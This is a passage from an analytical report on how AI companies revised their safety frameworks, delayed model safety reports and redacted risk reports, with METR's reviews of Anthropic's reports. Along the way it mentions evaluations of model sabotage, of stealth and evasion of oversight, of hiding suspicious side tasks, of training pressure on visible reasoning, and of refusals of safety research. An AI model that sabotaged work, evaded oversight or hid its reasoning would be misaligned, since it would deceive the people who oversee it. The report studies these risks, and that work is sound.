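| OpenAI, April 2025 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Blog post | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Blog post | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
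| Meta, April 2026 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Naver, July 2026 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 and 2026 | None | 88 | | | |

Excluding xAI, which explained nothing, these accounts omit 30% of the material changes entirely. For another 34%, they show roughly which part of the framework changed, but not how. For instance, when Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. One of those levels had referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure.

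Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also seem more willing to announce strengthenings than weakenings, since they failed to clearly identify 52% of the former and 70% of the latter. If vague mentions count as announcements, those figures fall to 30% and 33%, so the evidence that companies play down bad news is suggestive at best.

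The exact percentages also need some caution. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, assisted with the first round of coding, and Claude models did the reliability checks. Zhu's standard is also stricter than the Seoul text, which requires transparency and reasons but not an itemised list. A company can therefore leave a small change off its list without clearly breaking its promise, so a fair test of the duty has to look at which changes the company left out.

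### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and listed twelve changes in an appendix. One change allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI probably would not have listed this change if it were trying to hide weakened commitments.

But OpenAI did not list one new provision, which is in footnote 6 and concerns models derived from other models, so outsiders could find it only by reading the footnotes. A developer can fine-tune a model by training it further, distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it, or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely. Under the footnote, such derivatives ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original model was below OpenAI's "High" threshold. There is a sensible case for exempting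 compressed copies, since they are usually harmless if the original was, and repeating every precaution for each copy would waste effort. But fine-tuning can add abilities that the original lacked, so outsiders had good reason to want to know about the provision.

OpenAI's list of twelve changes also omits one that directly affects outside scrutiny. The beta promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when releasing models, so that outsiders could test them in more depth. Only a clause on third-party evaluation remains, and it leaves the matter to OpenAI's discretion. Stelling and colleagues point out that the beta also promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. They found no such process in any of the twelve current frameworks.

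The exception can't explain these omissions. Both versions of the framework are public, so a line about footnote 6 in the change log would have revealed nothing new. OpenAI's reasons for the change might have been sensitive, for example if they revealed plans to release a large family of fine-tuned models, but it could have listed the change and withheld the sensitive part of the explanation.

OpenAI included the clause about competitors in its list of changes, which made it possible for others to debate it. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers worry such provisions could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The Frontier Model Forum, of which OpenAI is a member, has replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both sides have a point. Overall, OpenAI partly met the duty to explain,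 but fell short on at least two changes that outsiders would have wanted to discuss.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's change was much larger. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to monitor a model's capabilities during training. If the model became capable enough to require Anthropic's stricter security standard before that standard was in place, Anthropic would pause training until it was. The company had also said it would delete model weights in some circumstances. Anthropic made these commitments without waiting for its competitors to do the same, but Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 also said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

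Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitments to pause training and to delete weights. The nearest equivalent is now a promise to delay development and deployment as needed if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The promise does not apply in a close race, when commercial pressure is greatest.

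In a long published explanation, Anthropic said it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and preferred to restructure the policy openly before its models reached the higher capability levels. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One serious argument for this approach is that if one developer stops while the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the developer that stopped loses its influence over what happens next. Another is that a promise a company expects to break is worth less than a smaller one it will keep.

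Stelling and colleagues criticise xAI and Google DeepMind for weakening commitments without clear justification. They credit Anthropic with "extensive public reasoning" and cite it as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that even the industry's leaders in safety were retreating from earlier commitments, and it named Anthropic first. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Both judgements of Anthropic can be true, because it explained its decision well but still removed the strongest promise in its policy. The Seoul text requires a company to give reasons, but it doesn't set a standard for them or forbid the company to weaken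 its framework.

Anthropic was open about the main change but not about all the smaller ones. Of the 86 material changes that Zhu found, 27 don't appear even in general terms in Anthropic's account, which ran to some 14,000 words. Anthropic dropped without comment its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. It has since withdrawn three earlier versions of that document from its publication portal, so readers can see a list of what changed between versions but can't check it.

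Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every change marked, for five revisions of the policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest. A redline would have been a simple way to disclose all of that revision's changes. When Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries missed two.

Anthropic had already softened its promise to pause before February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024, five months after signing the Seoul commitments, it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", using temporary measures if necessary. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of that revision. Some commitments to pause survived until 2026, which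 may be why the earlier change is easy to overlook.

### Revisions without any explanation

OpenAI and Anthropic told readers that they had revised their frameworks and described some of the changes. Meta, by contrast, replaced its framework in March 2025 with an altered file under the same version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, while the replacement covered only those that exceed them. A reader who had downloaded the first file would have had no reason to look for another. Meta was more open in April 2026, when it stated in its change log that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

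xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions. In its February 2025 draft, it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework followed in August without those thresholds, and the promise of outside testing had shrunk to a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI could say in its defence that people expect drafts to change. However, it was this draft that xAI had offered in answer to the Seoul deadline, and dropping a threshold soon after a model has passed it is just the kind of change for which the public needs a reason.

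That defence doesn't apply to the later revisions. Until June 2026, xAI's finished framework required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. xAI then replaced this numerical limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, again without an explanation. It could hardly have called the old limit a commercial secret, since it had already published the figure.

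## Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published a safety framework before the Seoul summit, so the complaint against it is about its reporting on one model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no model card, and for the next 22 days outsiders could read almost nothing about how it had tested the model for severe risks.

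### What Google published, and when

Reporters noticed within days that the safety report was missing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson didn't answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

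On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". According to TIME's later summary of her account, Google releases such versions in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes the card at the production launch. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

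Google published the first model card on 16 April, when it relabelled the model a "preview". *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a dossier by the campaign group PauseAI, describes the preview as essentially the same model. The card was short (TIME counted eight pages, Fortune six), covered safety tests only briefly and did not mention outside testers. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day that an AI governance expert had called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave results for specific tests and mentioned "third party external testers" without naming any.

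The longer version contained a finding that the public had good reason to want earlier. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without mitigations, and sets lower alert thresholds. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, reports that the model had reached none of the critical levels but had reached the alert threshold for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. On a new benchmark of hacking skills, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a model released in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on mitigations. Commitment II tells companies to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, as Google did here, but people had been using the model for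 more than three weeks, and probably more than a month, before they could read the result.

In the card, Google also said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It published a longer report in late June, three months after the public release. According to PauseAI, none of the documents Google published between April and June named the outside testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

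### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories accused the company of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and of breaching the trust of governments and the public.

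*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports for all future releases on a fixed timetable. They also wanted Google to name every government agency and independent organisation that tests a model, and to say when each one tested it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed their letter, compared an experimental release to a carmaker asking drivers to report back when the brakes fail.

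Google denied any breach. A spokesperson said that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", among them the Seoul commitments, and that its models undergo rigorous checks during development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson also told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had declined to disclose since April. The institute received the model only after its release on 25 March.

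That last detail is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reply. Most readers would take checks "as part of our development process" to mean checks before public release, yet hundreds of millions of people could use the model before the institute saw it. Google could say that development continued after March, since it issued a revised version in May and a final one later, and the institute may have seen the model before the final version.

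### Whether Google broke its promises

Press reports oversimplified the case. TIME and Nolan both wrote that companies had pledged to "publicly report" their risk assessments at a summit in February 2024. The summit took place in May, and the preamble's promise to "publicly report" covers capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Safety results fall under commitment VII, the general duty of public transparency.

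On a literal reading, Google kept the preamble's promise. It promoted the model's capabilities on the first day, and the model card covered limitations and uses. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the AI Lab Watch scorecard, made the main objection to the letter on similar grounds. He pointed out that a promise to report capabilities does not require a report at the time of public deployment, and that the White House commitments of 2023 had the same gap. He allowed that Google might have broken commitment I instead, depending on the facts. He also thought that public release was a bad time to demand reports, because most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models. In his view, Meta and xAI were doing far worse than Google.

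People who supported the letter replied that a promise to report on a model naturally sounds like a promise to report in time to be useful, most obviously at release. They argued that if Google had wanted two months, or had meant to test its best model every four months regardless of what it released in between, it could have said so when it signed. This is a good account of what the public was led to expect, but it's less convincing as a reading of the text. The same preamble sets a deadline for safety frameworks, so the drafters could have set one for these reports too, and they didn't.

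Another reply pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's dossier, which relies on commitments I and VIII, and to what Google had told TIME about the British institute. He apologised for criticising the letter before reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied over Gemini 2.5, but added that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular commitments. He was conceding an argument about the numbered commitments, so his point about dates still stands, and it applies equally to commitment VII.

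A deadline of a month after release might also produce better reports, because safety staff who must finish a report by release day may rush their tests or neglect more important work. The card of 16 April would have met that deadline, and the fuller results of 28 April would have missed it by a few days. One of the letter's defenders answered that the main complaint was that the delay suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it, rather than the wait itself.

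Commitment I requires companies to assess risks before deployment. Google said that it had done so, and nobody has shown otherwise. But the model card gives some support to the suspicion that it had not finished. Google wrote there that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it "confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it can assume that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. It therefore tests for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, but not necessarily before every release. The card doesn't date the tests of Gemini 2.5 itself, so some of them may have finished after the release on 25 March.

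The phrase "assess the risks" is probably broad enough to cover a reasoned forecast from an earlier model, and this forecast proved correct. But the new model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and under Google's own method, the next model can then no longer be presumed safe. Outsiders could not judge the forecast at the time because Google had not published it. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of commitment I, and the evidence seems to support that accusation but not much more.

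The British institute's late access adds less to this charge than it first seems. Under commitment I, companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google's home government under the text is the United States, so the commitment did not entitle the British institute to see the model before release. As Google's home government, the United States should also have been the first to receive the details that Google withheld from the public under commitment VII. Under the Seoul text, it therefore matters more whether an American agency tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not say in April, and the testers it named in August included no American government body.

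A supporter of the letter argued that if the British institute had no early access, it was fairly safe to assume that no other outside evaluator had it either. That may be true, but Google's statement to TIME did not specify when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis received the model. A company can also have good reasons to give a private tester access before a foreign government.

The case against Google is strongest on Commitment VIII. It requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks, so the duty covers the British institute regardless of which government counts as Google's own. Google didn't mention outsiders in its first card. In the second, it disclosed that they were involved but explained little about how. In April, Fortune's reporters asked Google directly about government testing, but the company did not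 answer publicly until the end of August.

The silence also left a gap in the published safety evidence. Google wrote in the card that it used both internal and outside tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it would "report solely on internal evaluations". Google's staff ran no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks because the outside testers covered chemistry. The public therefore got multiple-choice scores on chemistry but none of the outside testers' findings.

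Google does have a defence, because Commitment VIII sets no deadline and doesn't require names or a new explanation for each model. A general description of how Google uses outside evaluators might have been enough. But in its transparency report to the OECD, Google wrote only that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a critical level. This leaves unclear whether any government was involved. Google remedied part of the breach in August, five months late, with answers given through a magazine.

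### The reasons Google gave

Google did not rely on the exception in any of its public statements in this dispute. It said that the release was experimental, that a report was coming, that it publishes detailed reports once per model family, and finally that it was keeping its commitments. The first three statements are about timing, and Google never claimed that publishing the missing card would do disproportionate harm. It almost certainly knew it could make that claim, since Nolan and Kahn quoted the exception in their article of 9 April.

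The "experimental" explanation assumes that the duty to report begins at a production launch, but the signatories didn't tie their reporting duties to any launch, and Google was advertising this model as its most capable. The label could matter only under commitment I, which uses the word "deploying" without defining it. Accepting the label there would let a company release a model to everyone without owing a risk assessment, as long as it called the model experimental.

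Google sometimes gave ordinary scientific reasons for holding back details in the card. It kept some test questions from the team building the model so that the team couldn't tune the model to them. It gave only high-level findings from its tests of stealth (whether a model can evade oversight) because it planned to publish the details in a paper, which it had done by 9 May. It gave no reason for leaving out the outside testers' results. Some may well have contained hazardous details about weapons, which the exception could have covered. But that hazard would have been a much weaker reason for leaving out a sentence on whether the testers agreed with Google's own conclusion.

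The rush to release the model is a more plausible explanation than commercial sensitivity for Google's delay in publishing safety results and naming testers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first had grown and that safety standards were slipping across the industry. Google published the main results within five weeks, while the model was still new and of interest to rivals, and named three of its testers as soon as the letter became news, so neither looks like a secret it needed to protect. It may still have had commercial worries that it didn't mention.

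### GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

Google's competitors also published less than their critics expected that spring, and they didn't need the commercial-sensitivity exception either. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not publish a safety report for it. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

OpenAI's argument is better than Google's because it uses the Seoul definition of frontier AI, which GPT-4.1 did not meet. Google's own model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro supports this argument. In it, o3 outscores GPT-4.1 on all six benchmarks where the two are compared, with 83.3% against 66.3% on graduate-level science questions and 69.1% against 54.6% on a software engineering test. However, OpenAI made this judgement about its own model, and the definition allows a company to release a widely used model without a report whenever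 it has a stronger one. Even when OpenAI accepted that it owed a report, it could be as slow as Google. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and, according to TIME, published the safety report 22 days later.

Meta could not easily have denied that Llama 4 was a frontier model, and it published a card for it. Nolan found the card about as brief and limited in detail as Google's first card, and safety researchers criticised it. The signatories set no minimum content for such reports, so it is difficult to call a card with little detail a breach. Such a card may also attract less attention than a missing one, although a reader might learn almost as little from it.

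### What Google now reports about outside testers

Google has since become more open. In November 2025 it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks and is separate from the model card. The next month Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode on its website as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3. It had left these names out of the Gemini 2.5 card in April, so it evidently saw no lasting harm in publishing them.

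Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is more than 90 pages long. It has a general section on independent external safety testing, another on work with other third parties, and separate sections on external testing for three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, Google had covered the whole subject in a few words. The sections are only about a page each. The part that assesses Argon's capabilities for escaping human control has no section on external testing, though outsiders may have examined that risk too.

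The value of such sections depends on whether readers can learn who tested the model, for how long and with what access. Companies can publish all of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine testers for one of Google's competitors, including the British and American government institutes, and the risks each examined. It also reports that the longest continuous access any of them had before release was between two and three weeks.

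Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google brings in external parties "where required or appropriate", which still leaves the decision largely to Google. It could therefore drop the new sections from its next report without departing from the framework, although commitment VIII would still require an explanation.

Google has also improved its timing. It made Argon available to everyone on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and published an account of its safety work the same day (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). But a limited group had access earlier. On 30 September Google said it would give the model only to that group and withhold it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The safety report is dated October, so unless Google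 gave them an earlier version, those first users had the model before the report. That is much easier to defend than the March 2025 release, because this time access really was limited. The lawmakers had asked Google to count deployment from the day the public can use a model, and by that definition Argon's safety report was on time.

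## Anthropic's redacted risk reports

Anthropic's redactions are a better test of the exception than the missing frameworks or Google's late model card, because Anthropic says it redacts to protect hazardous details and commercial secrets. Judging by what the companies said, those concerns had little to do with the other two cases. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how much danger its current models pose. It marks the passages it has removed, and it lets METR read the unredacted text and comment on it publicly.

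### How METR reviews a report

Anthropic sends a small team at METR the full report, including the passages it plans to cut. The team questions Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and then publishes its own review. For the first two reports, METR judged the redactions on four criteria: what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The third criterion is close to the weighing test in commitment VII, but here an outsider applies it.

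Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reads METR's text before publication and can remove confidential information, but METR can tell readers when this has happened. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR therefore still depends on Anthropic for the material.

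### The pilot report of October 2025

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic removed technical details about how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how its internal research was progressing. It cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons.

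METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR thought that competitors could plausibly have gained from the redacted details, and that publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety and might even have done some harm. It also valued the marks because they assured readers that Anthropic had cut nothing else.

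The only redactions that affected METR's assessment concerned how much more "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had removed. METR relied on the redacted information when it agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1, but it couldn't directly verify the compute estimates, so readers who accept its conclusion are also relying on Anthropic for those estimates.

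METR's most useful finding came from questioning Anthropic, not from reading the redacted text. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It had hoped to check those answers by interviewing employees, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

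Readers of the pilot report could see where text had been redacted and that an outsider who had read the redacted text agreed with the conclusion. But they could not have caught the mistake about training pressure, because they had no way of knowing to ask about it.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company says in the introduction to its *Sabotage Risk Report* that it removed text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk" or reveal business secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason is almost a paraphrase of commitment VII. It is also stricter than Anthropic's framework at the end of 2025, which did not mention the public benefit.

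However, Anthropic doesn't attribute this wording to Seoul. In the introduction, it traces the report to a commitment under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may have had the Seoul text in mind, or it may have arrived at similar wording because most people who try to balance secrecy against openness do.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR thought this label broadly right, although one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic removed the fifth passage for public safety, and METR would have added operational security to that label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's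 understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself.

The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, so readers lost very little from these five cuts. But the cuts cover only text that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether any of those answers belonged in the report.

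Some of Anthropic's private answers to METR mattered more than the redactions. Anthropic argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and capabilities were similar to Opus 4.5's. After learning in private how much the scale and training had changed, METR thought the difference was too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer strong reassurance. Readers can see that METR disagreed, but not the facts behind the disagreement. This was also the only subject on which METR reworded its review to reveal less when Anthropic checked it, though METR says none of its major conclusions rested on what it removed. METR also questioned why Opus 4.6 was less likely than its predecessors to refuse to help with safety research. Anthropic explained in private and METR dropped the point, so readers know that METR was satisfied but not why.

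METR's review made other private answers public. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for anything that might reward power-seeking, and it wrote that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of them. METR reported that the figure was 4%. METR also disclosed that one of Anthropic's published tests, which measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. Anthropic let METR publish both facts, so it is unlikely to have considered them too sensitive for its own report.

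METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks with no major incident, which is evidence anyone could weigh without Anthropic's help.

### Missing evidence in the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February 2026, with a section on the danger that its models might automate scientific research, especially AI research. METR finished reviewing this section in the spring. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. Based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

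METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the section contained no redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment. METR also drew on its previous review, including the five redacted passages, which came from the Opus 4.6 report. Yet the automated R&D section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey. METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic should have published it.

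The survey shows how much a short summary can leave out. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR obtained the questions and found that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic's statement would therefore have been true even if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

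This wasn't quite true. A careful reader could learn from the model's system card that five employees had first given other answers and that Anthropic had followed up with them. Only someone with private information could learn that one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) pointed out in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

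Neither ground for redaction plausibly covers the wording of a staff survey. The wording would not help anyone build a weapon and would be of little use to a competitor, and Anthropic let METR describe it without redacting anything. A rule about marking redactions would not have helped either, because the report only summarised the survey results, so there was no redaction to mark.

METR agreed mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. A reader could therefore reach the same conclusion largely without Anthropic's evidence. That will not be possible for a model that Anthropic uses only internally, because outsiders will have no experience of it.

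### The August 2026 report and the missing incident

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Anthropic redacted one incident in full and published a criticism of that decision in the same report.

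The criticism came from an instance of Claude, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude rated the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

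Claude's 24-minute review was not independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own product, and the review opened by noting this conflict of interest. But Anthropic called its criticisms fair. This matters because if Anthropic could have given an abstracted account of the incident, the exception did not cover removing it entirely. Anthropic said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address two of Claude's other criticisms in more detail. The Next Web reports no such remark about the redaction, and does not say which ground Anthropic gave for it.

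A public reader can conclude that something informative happened, but not what it was or how serious it was. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked from the internal version of the report. They had no other evidence, and described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports, but had not done so by the time of The Next Web's article.

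In its August report, Anthropic also described its research speed-up more confidently than its private text supported. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

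The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high. But it left readers thinking the company was safely below a figure it might already have passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A black bar in the August report would have shown readers that text was missing, but not that the missing text weakened the sentence they had just read.

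### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study was METR's own investigation rather than a commentary on a company report. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed staff, but it did not ask to use the unreleased models.

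Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also thought that AI's help with research now accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. METR listed the important evidence in a table that showed what it could and could not discuss.

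In the earlier reviews, Anthropic's power over METR's text had made almost no difference.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What Anthropic's check removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Report with and without redactions, internal documents, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Review before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 report | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | One detail about scale and training |
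| May 2026, automated research | Supplement on the evidence, including the survey questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the August report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, research acceleration | About 11 weeks of internal data, staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

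METR's November assessment was by far the most heavily redacted, as one would expect, since METR had its widest access for that review and wider access turns up more secrets. It also probably gave the public more new information than any earlier review, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wished for fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

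Mowshowitz also explains why it mattered so much that Anthropic let METR publish scores for some unreleased models. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. He thinks that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

These scores are the part of the case that readers can examine themselves. They come from a composite index of many benchmarks, and in METR's main analysis they rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The published evidence therefore supports some acceleration, but it does not settle whether the rate of improvement rose only slightly or nearly tripled.

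METR narrowed the range partly with evidence that readers can't see. It also relied partly on such evidence for its rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress again, which is what readers most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Full publication would have let other experts offer their own interpretations, though it might not have settled these questions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

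METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Its role had also changed. In 2025 and early 2026 it read passages that Anthropic had cut from its own reports and told the public whether the cuts were reasonable. In November Anthropic cut METR's evidence, and Brinsa points out that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Far more was missing this time, and METR did not repeat its earlier finding that the redactions struck a reasonable balance.

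### Acceleration as a ground for withholding

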